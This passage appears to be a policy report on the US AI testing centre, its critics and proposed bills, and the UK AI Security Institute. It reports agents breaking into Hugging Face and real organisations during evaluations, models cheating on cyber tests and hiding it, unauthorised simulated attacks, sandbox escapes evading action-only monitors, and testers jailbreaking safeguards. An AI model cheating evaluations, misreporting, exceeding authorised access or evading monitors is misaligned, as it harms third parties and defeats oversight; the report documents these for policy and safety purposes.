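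Winfree also worried about the safety body's staff. He singled out Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%. His criticism combines two complaints, that the staff come from a few companies and that they belong to one school of thought. These complaints fit together poorly, because someone who thinks AI might kill most people is not an obvious ally of the companies building it.

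Supporters point out that smaller firms and non-profits also signed the 2024 letters, and the Free Software Foundation has little to gain from protecting Google. They can also say that few people know how to test frontier models and that many of them have worked for the companies that make the models. Both replies are reasonable, but people who agree about which risks matter will tend to write tests for those risks, and outsiders can correct them only if the centre publishes its work. The White House's order to stop publishing assessments in June 2026 therefore strengthened this objection.

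In 2024 Cruz warned of an institute run by "White House political officials and members of big tech". The removal of Collin Burns showed that political control was a more visible problem than industry control in 2026. Cruz's warning about political officials fits the centre better under Trump than it did under Biden.

### Costs that small firms cannot carry

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group for smaller government, argued in 2025 that the early leaders in AI lobby for regulation because they can afford the compliance costs and newcomers cannot (Williams, Savickas and colleagues, *Comments of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance*). If preparing for an evaluation occupied four engineers for three months, a company with 4,000 engineers would lose 0.1% of its engineering time that quarter, while a start-up with 20 would lose 20%.

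Supporters have a good answer for now, because participation is voluntary, the centre concentrates on frontier models, and very large companies make most American frontier models. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model does not need an evaluation. S. 4178 would also have required Congress's auditors to report on obstacles to AI innovation, including how voluntary standards affect the ability of companies of all sizes to compete. The objection would become serious if companies needed an evaluation to release a model or sell it to the government.

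Williams and colleagues also warned that guidance or officially approved datasets can discourage experimentation, and that officials' mistakes then spread across an entire industry. This could happen even without a legal requirement to comply. If the centre wrongly classed some chemistry questions as dangerous and every developer trained its models to refuse them, students and researchers would meet the same unnecessary refusals everywhere.

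Some critics of regulation have accepted the centre on these terms. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2026 that the government needed no coercive power because the centre's voluntary tests were already rigorous. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, worried that paperwork, mainly from state governments, would crush small developers. He wanted NIST and the centre, rather than the states, to oversee the safety of frontier models, and said Congress could give them more authority and money to do so.

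### Dangers that had never happened

Cruz said in 2024 that the existential dangers of AI were "all theoretical" and that nobody had seen such damage. Thierer complained that policymakers were borrowing worst-case scenarios from science fiction. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI and crypto czar, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Cruz also objected that these fears took attention away from harms people were already suffering, such as fake explicit images. He wanted Congress to deal with those harms first, and he had a bill that would make platforms remove the images.

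In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and AI agents broke into other outside systems that year too. It is no longer credible to call the dangers of frontier models theoretical, because the agents got into real systems that nobody had meant them to attack. But Cruz had mocked the idea of human extinction, which these incidents did not threaten, and in 2024 he had already accepted that cybersecurity was probably a real risk. An AI-designed pandemic and an AI takeover are still only predictions. The objection that the dangers are theoretical therefore applies to only some of the centre's work, and least of all to its cybersecurity tests.

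The break-ins are also a problem for supporters, because they happened during tests. Companies ran those tests, not the centre, but a badly isolated evaluation can cause the harm it is meant to detect. More testing therefore does not automatically make anyone safer.

### Delay

Sacks had already been warning that too much "pessimism" could make the country lose the race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). By June 2026, he and other White House advisers were saying that overzealous testing could slow deployment whoever ran it, according to the Hindustan Times reprint. That month he told an interviewer that "every month counts" because the US was only six to nine months ahead of China. He said an "FDA for AI" could make the US lose the race, but conceded that Anthropic's Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House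 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

The FDA is the US agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them. Critics think it is slow because officials are blamed when a drug they approved harms patients, but rarely when a good drug arrives late, since few people can say which patients it would have saved. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* cites a 2007 argument by Henry Miller and David Henderson that a "fearful regulator" slows development and demands unnecessary tests to protect itself from blame. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of AIDS patients and activists who protested outside the agency in 1988 to demand experimental treatments.

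The analogy fits a licensing agency much better than it fits the US centre, which does not approve models. Sacks's arithmetic also needs care. If the American lead is six to nine months, delaying a release by one month would not necessarily shorten it by a month, because a developer can train its next model while evaluators examine the last one. The company first loses sales and users, and its technical lead shrinks only if the lost revenue or feedback slows later work.

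### How a voluntary test becomes a rule

The objection that has held up best is that voluntary arrangements do not stay voluntary. A government can invite companies to submit their models, come to expect them to, and then use some other power against a company whose model worries officials. Until then, supporters can truthfully say that nobody has to take part.

Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for testing frontier models. Sacks acknowledged fears that it "could morph into an 'FDA for AI'" but replied that it expressly forbade new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). When Anthropic later decided to expand access to Mythos and Fable, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models, even those living in the US, according to *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026),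 written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Londoño writes that Anthropic found the ban too complex to enforce and shut the models down, then had to negotiate privately to have the controls lifted.

Londoño called the result "a licensing system in disguise" and thought it worse in some ways than the FDA, which follows an established process and decides on technical grounds. Here officials published no standard for what made a model dangerous, and companies had no formal way to appeal. He concluded that companies that decline the tests should expect retaliation.

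Supporters of the centre reply, correctly, that it has no regulatory power, and S. 4178 stated that its section on the institute gave the director of NIST no new enforcement authority. But that does not protect a company from the rest of the government. Closing the centre would not have protected Anthropic either, because export controls do not depend on it. Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and had received assurances that it was safe. According to Londoño, the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert-led evaluation. In this case, the damage seems to have come from officials acting without involving the government's own testers.

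Londoño wanted Congress to pass a law that covered only significant risks and set clear limits on regulators. S. 4178 would have done only part of this. It would have given the institute a legal basis, but it had no section limiting the use of export controls against a model.

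## The case for keeping the centre but giving it a security and competition mission

The third camp agrees with the critics that regulation could make the US lose its lead, but still wants the government to have its own testers. It would keep the centre voluntary and focus it on national security and foreign competition. Developers can repair weaknesses the centre finds in American models before an adversary exploits them, while any it finds in Chinese models give buyers a reason to choose American products. "Leadership" in this argument mostly means sales and influence over standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this case when he renamed the institute in June 2025.

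### Lutnick's six tasks

In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. He then promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, called the language "somewhat contradictory". The two promises are compatible if the standards are voluntary, which seems to be what Lutnick meant. At an awards event on the day of the announcement, he described the centre as "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

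Two of the six tasks largely continued existing work. The centre would help the rest of NIST write guidelines on AI security and help companies develop voluntary standards. It would also sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for dangers to national security.

Another two tasks concerned foreign AI. Lutnick wanted the centre to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI and assess the state of international competition. He also wanted it to search adversaries' systems for security flaws, "malign foreign influence" and backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider take control or trigger harmful behaviour. The GLM-5.2 assessment is the kind of work he had in mind. These two tasks are the best argument for the third camp's position, because customers can rarely find a backdoor themselves and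 have good reason to distrust an American company's verdict on its Chinese rival.

The centre would also coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on how to test models. Lutnick gave this job to a small office with no power to make larger agencies cooperate.

The centre's remaining diplomatic task was to represent US interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It would work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards".

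A testing office could help with the first of these duties by supplying evidence. If a foreign regulator demanded a test that the centre had already run, American officials could ask the regulator to accept the centre's results. But foreign buyers may doubt the centre's verdict on a Chinese model if it also argues for American companies' interests. The centre did report some favourable findings about GLM-5.2, and it needs to keep doing so for foreigners to believe the unfavourable ones.

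### What the AI Action Plan added

In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that the centre study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them "as appropriate". The release of the GLM-5.2 assessment in July 2026, after officials had told the centre to stop publishing, fits that recommendation. The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk management framework.

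The centre would work with frontier developers to evaluate risks to national security, such as new kinds of cyberattack and help with weapons of mass destruction, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would also work with AI and cybersecurity companies to prepare incident response teams for AI. This work would cover standards, best practices and "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders take to the site of an attack. The plan encouraged NIST and other agencies to prioritise recruitment.

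People outside the administration who wanted some government testing liked this part of the plan. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) listed the national-security evaluations first among the plan's promising ideas, but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* praised the White House for handling risks through "information sharing, oversight, and R&D" instead of sweeping regulation.

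Congress endorsed the mission but added little funding for it. The 2026 funding deal gave the centre up to $10 million of the $55 million for AI research at NIST, and directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. For 2027, the president requested an increase of $17 million, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). (The more common figure of $27 million seems to add the same increase to a base of $10 million.) Gates and Szakal said the money would pay for tests and promote "global adoption of American AI" and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

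The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, or about 14%. NIST said it would protect AI and cybersecurity from the cut. But Lutnick's plan relies on other parts of NIST for much of the standards work, so the centre's larger budget might not bring a matching increase in its influence over standards.

### Cooperation or pressure

Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Tech Policy Press), objected that the renamed centre was interested in "capture" and no longer in collaboration, and summed up the new message as "Countries must do what America says, or else." The US had hosted the first meeting of the International Network, the group of government AI testing bodies, in November 2024. Seven months later, Lutnick told the centre to resist other governments' rules and dominate standards.

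She also objected that the centre had dropped some of its predecessor's priorities. The predecessor was supposed to work with universities and civil society, whereas Lutnick called the centre "industry's primary point of contact". She feared that a focus on threats to the state would leave out bias and discrimination, which researchers had already documented well.

Some of Oduro's own evidence suggests that the change was less sudden. At a NIST workshop in November 2023, she asked for all the proposed working groups to consider civil society's concerns. NIST did not do this, and the planned group on society and technology became one on safety and security. She conceded that the Biden administration had also meant the institute to show American dominance, and that Britain had turned its institute towards security in early 2025.

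Defenders emphasise that the centre kept its core mission. MacKenzie argued that this reflected support from both parties, industry and the public for keeping American leadership in AI. This continuity rebuts the charge that Lutnick had abandoned testing, but it does little to address Oduro's complaint about other countries. The Senate bill of February 2026 addresses that complaint better, because it would give the centre a legal basis and create a coalition with allies to cooperate on standards. The centre also continued to work with the UK institute.

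Oduro's "or else" overstates the centre's power, because the centre cannot punish a foreign government. Pressure would have to come from trade negotiators or export control officials. Other countries can decline a voluntary standard, and announcing "dominance" as the goal gives them a reason to choose a different one.

### Where the testing should happen

NIST has the specialists and the working relationships with developers. As a civilian agency, it can also share findings with the public and other researchers more easily than a security agency can. But the centre does only unclassified tests and has little influence over decisions made elsewhere. The Commerce Department's main purpose, promoting economic growth, could also conflict with safety.

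Some lawmakers would therefore move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Two people told Transformer that others on the House Science Committee have considered moving it to the Departments of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The Energy Department already has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Transformer did not expect the centre to leave NIST soon.

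Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wants model testing to give more weight to security. The Wall Street Journal, in a report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, described Trump's June 2026 executive order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials saw the halt to the centre's publications that month as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control. These officials were also annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the centre's power. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

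The Super Intelligence Force brought coordination closer to the president in October. Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the War Department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. Trump told the force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumer groups and operators of critical infrastructure, the Hindustan Times reported. He did not describe it as a testing body. Under an agreement Trump had announced days earlier, companies would use "independent auditors" to check whether their systems worked as intended, so some testing may end up outside the government.

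On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would give the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and helps secure government systems. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would have to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before release, and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk, a developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity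 and security clearances to replace this kind of review.

Moving the testing to the NSA would strengthen the government if it gave the testers information they now lack. The NSA probably knows things about hostile states' hacking methods that no unclassified test can include, so it is well placed to judge whether a model would make a real attack easier. It has no comparable advantage in biology or chemistry, and would need to borrow experts for those parts of the review.

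A move could also drive away people the government cannot easily replace. Kratsios told Congress in July that testers could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted to attract talented people for "tours of duty" (FedScoop). Some of those people may not want a classified job where they can never publish. Analysts told the Journal that public reports were unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. They also thought companies might change their release plans if they feared that security officials would call a model risky and delay it.

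The worst arrangement would be two teams asking the same companies for the same access, with neither sharing its results. The government could keep most of the benefits of both by leaving the tests with the centre and having the NSA contribute classified evidence. The centre and the NSA already worked together on the October guidance about incidents during training. Being closer to the White House might also help, but only if decision-makers used the test results. They seem to have made little use of the results in the June dispute over Anthropic's models, when Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to restore access while another White House official pushed competing demands.

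The administration cannot freely relocate the centre, because the 2026 funding deal required agencies to get congressional approval before shifting money to relocate offices or staff, or to create or eliminate programmes. But the White House can give the centre's work to another agency and leave the office where it is.

### The bills and the money

The 2026 proposals differ most over whether testing should stay voluntary. John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn also sponsor the Future of AI Innovation Act, the Senate bill revived by Cantwell and Young (MeriTalk). The House bill with $20 million a year is Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte, a Republican, also drafted the Great American AI Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Cantwell published a separate framework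 for frontier AI on 7 October (MeriTalk).

| Proposal | Money for the centre | Powers | Location of testing | Progress | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | No sum reported | Voluntary standards, test tools and safeguards against misuse | NIST | Introduced in February | MeriTalk |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Puts the current voluntary role into law; orders a study of further powers | NIST, with a study of moving it | Unanimous committee approval in June | Roll Call, Transformer |
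| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Licenses private auditors, which frontier developers would have to use | Commerce Department, outside NIST | Draft, not introduced as of July | Transformer |
| American AI Security Act | No sum reported | Compulsory review before release | NSA, under Commerce rules | Introduced in November; referred to two committees | MeriTalk |
| Cantwell's framework | No sum reported | Federal safety standards, independent audits before release and incident reports | Government and independent testers, using NIST standards | Policy outline | MeriTalk |

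The House bill's $20 million is twice the centre's current appropriation but less than the president requested. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. According to Transformer, a House rule also prevented the committee from exceeding the appropriators' $20 million ceiling. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, to remove the bill's cap on hiring technical experts. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher sum, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have backed the $100 million. Bullock told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better".

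The Senate bill is closest to Lutnick's mission in its treatment of China. It would bar organisations controlled by foreign adversaries from using NIST's resources, and exclude China from the standards coalition unless it met conditions on trade. Cantwell's October framework also calls for common safety standards with allies, but adds an emergency communication channel with China for serious AI incidents, modelled on the Cold War "red phone".

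A law that only made the centre permanent would protect it from abolition, but officials could still ignore its tests. The Great American AI Act would not fully solve this, because developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could reject its recommendations. Obernolte's separate FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills. The centre's tests would be much more useful to a secretary with that power. But the power would also make the voluntary office that Lutnick described part of a system of regulation, as critics expected.

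Congress has not settled the centre's 2027 funding either. The House's spending proposal would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that Senate appropriators published their draft on 12 November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields in which the committee wants NIST and two other science agencies to strengthen American competitiveness. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, both the sums and the limits on how the administration may use them are still under negotiation.

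Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Lofgren is in line to lead House Science. Lofgren named AI as one of her priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026), though she expected politics to make it harder to legislate on than quantum computing or fusion. She also wants stricter instructions on how agencies spend their money, which could help protect the centre's budget.

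The larger bills are less certain to pass. By July, disagreement over whether to override state AI laws had nearly killed the Great American AI Act. Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and may proceed without Obernolte. Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. Democrats also disagree about which agency should be in charge of testing. Gottheimer wants the NSA to do it, while Senator Mark Warner, who may soon chair the committee that oversees the NSA, has proposed a process led by NIST.

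## How the United Kingdom built its institute

While Congress debates the US centre's future, Britain has given its AI Security Institute (AISI) far more money and a place close to the prime minister, but no more legal power than the US centre has. AISI is the closest comparison to the US centre because it tests many of the same American models on the same voluntary terms.

### From Bletchley Park to the Cabinet Office

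Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. No other government had such a body. AISI reported that by February 2024 it had hired 23 researchers and begun testing models before their release, and that by May it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco. In its accounts for the year to March 2026, AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026).

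The institute, which describes itself as a start-up inside government, recruits heavily from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025 and still had that title in mid-2026. Having an interim director does not seem to have held the British institute back, although critics of the US centre point to its lack of a permanent one.

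In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, and a new AI Taskforce there would lead overall strategy. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such reorganisations take 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", and asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum. Government spokesperson Ruth Anderson pointed to the new AI minister's role in the cabinet, Computer Weekly reported.

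The institute has kept testing and publishing since the move. Being close to the prime minister could still expose it to the political pressure that critics fear at the US centre. But outsiders can check its reports for signs of that pressure, which they can no longer do with most of the US centre's model assessments.

### Eight times the money, or six

AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, or roughly $88 million at about $1.33 to the pound. The Associated Press put the British budget at about eight times the US centre's in November 2026, while Transformer had put it at almost six times in July. The ratios differ because they rely on different figures for the US centre's budget.

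| US figure | What it counts | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Annual appropriation | 8.8 |
| $11 million | Starting point in the president's 2027 request | 8.0 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan | 5.9 |
| $20 million | Annual sum in the House's AI Security and Innovation Act | 4.4 |
| $28 million | President's request for 2027 | 3.1 |

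The Associated Press counted only the $10 million that Congress appropriated, which makes the US budget closer to one-ninth of the British one. Transformer also counted the loan, so its figure is a better guide to what the centre can spend in 2026. Britain would still spend three times as much under the president's request. The Institute for Progress's $84 million version of the centre would bring the two budgets almost level.

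Budgets also leave out the UK institute's priority access to publicly funded supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion. The institute has more than £15 million (about $20 million) for outside research, twice the US centre's annual appropriation. Partners have added money to one of its programmes, the Alignment Project, bringing it to £27 million. In February 2026 the project announced grants to 60 teams working on how to make AI systems behave as intended.

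### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

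The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. Its first technical results, in May 2024, had already covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the abilities of agents, and safeguards. After the change, it still worked on subjects other than weapons and crime. It studied whether chatbots misinform voters, published research in *Science* on how AI persuades people, and ran a pilot on AI and workplace productivity. It also expanded its work on models that escape human control, the most traditional "safety" subject.

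The timing suggests American influence. Vance had given his Paris speech earlier the same week, and Britain had joined the US in declining to sign the summit's declaration. But in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) gave a domestic explanation, presenting the change as part of the government's plans for growth, national security and protection from crime. Britain also dropped the word "safety" four months before Lutnick did. It probably chose the new name with Washington in mind, but it did not copy Lutnick's commercial mission. The UK institute's account of its own work mentions no duty to help British industry.

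### How a government without AI giants gets in

The UK institute has no power to demand a model from developers, so it relies on agreements with them. It has kept adding to these, including an expanded research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and one with Microsoft in May 2026. In return, a company gets free work from specialists who try to break its product before criminals do. In May 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four of the specialists try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm, according to The Star's reprint, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

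OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, shows how extensive this access can be. OpenAI let the institute read the reasoning of the automated monitor that screens the model's answers, gave it the exact wording of the rules, and showed it in real time how the filters classified each attempt. An ordinary attacker would have none of this information. The institute reported ways round the safeguards, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, and the institute tried again.

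In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving the institute early access. It was the first time the company had excluded the institute, and it did give access to similar organisations in the US. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, said British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

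Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that the decision had caused concern among institute staff and other officials. The break was short, since the institute's December report includes tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Still, the episode showed that a company can leave the institute out of pre-release testing. The US government could also block British testers' access to an American model through export controls like those of June 2026, even if the developer wanted their help.

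### What the institute has found

The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, said its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, compared with minutes for the previous generation of models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a roughly 40-fold improvement. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

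Some of its 2026 work bears directly on the race with China. In July it found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A joint assessment with the US centre, also published that month, found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading American ones in cyber capability. The US centre was under orders at the time to stop publishing assessments. This was the second time it had published one of a Chinese model despite those orders, which makes it seem more likely that such assessments were deliberately exempted.

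The institute also found that its tests could be misleading. It ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five tried to cheat, for example by looking up answers online or probing the software that scored them. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time when asked. More capable models did not cheat more often, so the institute attributed the cheating to training rather than ability. A model's final score may therefore overstate its skill.

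Monitoring is one way to catch such behaviour. Developers commonly have a second AI model watch an agent's actions and read the reasoning the agent writes down as it works. On 2 December 2026 the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

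One reason is that models now need to write down less of their working. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without showing any working, up from about six minutes for the previous best among the tested models. In another experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated isolated computing environment (a sandbox) while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, against less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

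The researchers measured that 45% after switching off the model's safeguards, and they excluded the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The result is a reason to be wary of monitors that see only actions, but it is weak evidence of how often a model would try to escape in ordinary use.

### What the system cards show

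Transformer claims that the system cards report vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by the US centre. The GPT-5.6 document supports the part about the UK institute. It has four sections on the institute's work, covering cyber capability, alignment, monitoring and safeguards. In every round of safeguard testing, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

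The institute also found that GPT-5.6 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 had managed two. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the institute cautioned that real company networks are larger and better defended. Even so, a foreign government had specific, practical knowledge about an American product before the public could use it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also names the UK institute in four headings, which cover tests of cyber capability, resistance to attack, alignment and how easily a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. No heading in either document names the US centre.

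But OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 weakens the inference that the US centre had nothing to contribute. It included a section on the centre's cyber evaluations next to one on the UK institute's. The centre's name disappeared from such section headings around the time the White House was intervening in the centre's announcements and publications. The centre also seems to have tested one of Anthropic's restricted models in June. Some of its work plausibly continued without being made public, though it may also have done less.

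On the public evidence, the UK institute probably knew more than the US centre about GPT-5.6's safeguards, because it had more staff, unusually deep access and several rounds of testing. The broader claim that the British government knows more about American models than the US government does is much harder to support, because companies choose what the public documents contain. The National Security Agency and other agencies can also test models in secret, the two institutes have an agreement to share research, and Anthropic's decision in September temporarily gave American testers the advantage.

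Britain's larger advantage may be that its testers' findings reach people in power. Leung advised the prime minister on AI while serving as the institute's chief technology officer. Transformer also reports that the institute contributes to regulators' work and collaborates with the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends the country's networks. The US centre appears to have had little influence in the dispute over Mythos and Fable.

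### Too little power, and some accidents of its own

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (4 September 2026), she asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering legal requirements. She also asked what companies must report after such incidents.

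The same letter objected to a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Clifford's case does not concern the institute directly, but the institute is open to the same suspicion because it recruits from OpenAI and Google and depends on their goodwill. Its best defence is its published findings. In September it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models, which an institute anxious to please OpenAI would have been very unlikely to publicise.

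During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents under the institute's control took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report and later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). In October it described new security measures and admitted that more work remained. The incident was a serious failure for a body that advises others on containment, and it shows that extra money and staff do not make dangerous tests safe.

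A British law could give the institute a right to test models before companies sell them in Britain. That would prevent a repeat of the Mythos 5.1 refusal only if the developer valued British customers enough to comply. The developer could also launch in the US first and in Britain later, and no British law could override an American export control.

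## How other governments have organised similar bodies

Britain's institute was the first of its kind, and most of the bodies that followed are much smaller. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, the European Union, France, Australia and India have set one up since early 2024. Some are offices in a ministry, and others belong to a university or research institute. Japan's institute answers to a dozen ministries and agencies, and the EU's body enforces a law.

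### The first wave

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as they were in October 2024. All three were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. They planned to evaluate models, and supported that work by doing research, writing standards and cooperating with other governments. Only Britain had published much about actual evaluations.

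The study described the lack of power as partly an advantage, because a small office of experts that hands out no money and imposes no penalties can avoid a lot of bureaucracy and political trouble. It also suggested that companies let government testers in partly because they feared stricter rules if they refused.

The study recorded three criticisms of the model. The institutes might specialise so narrowly that they neglected competitiveness or bias, might duplicate existing standards bodies, and might be too close to the companies they tested.

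Some of this description is now out of date. Araujo and colleagues expected Japan's institute to borrow other institutes' tests, because it had said it would do no research and development of its own, but Japan's government now wants it to build its own. Mandates have also widened beyond questions such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. In March 2026, Japan's institute published a guidebook for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer.

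The study also suggested that a second wave of institutes, possibly including those of France and India, might focus more on innovation. That was a reasonable guess, but the first wave changed priorities too, as the British and American name changes show. In December 2025 the International Network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

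### The eight bodies compared

The figures for Japan and Australia date from 2025 and 2026. Most of the others date from 2024 or early 2025, and some of those were only plans.

| Body | Start | Host | Money | Staff | Main work |
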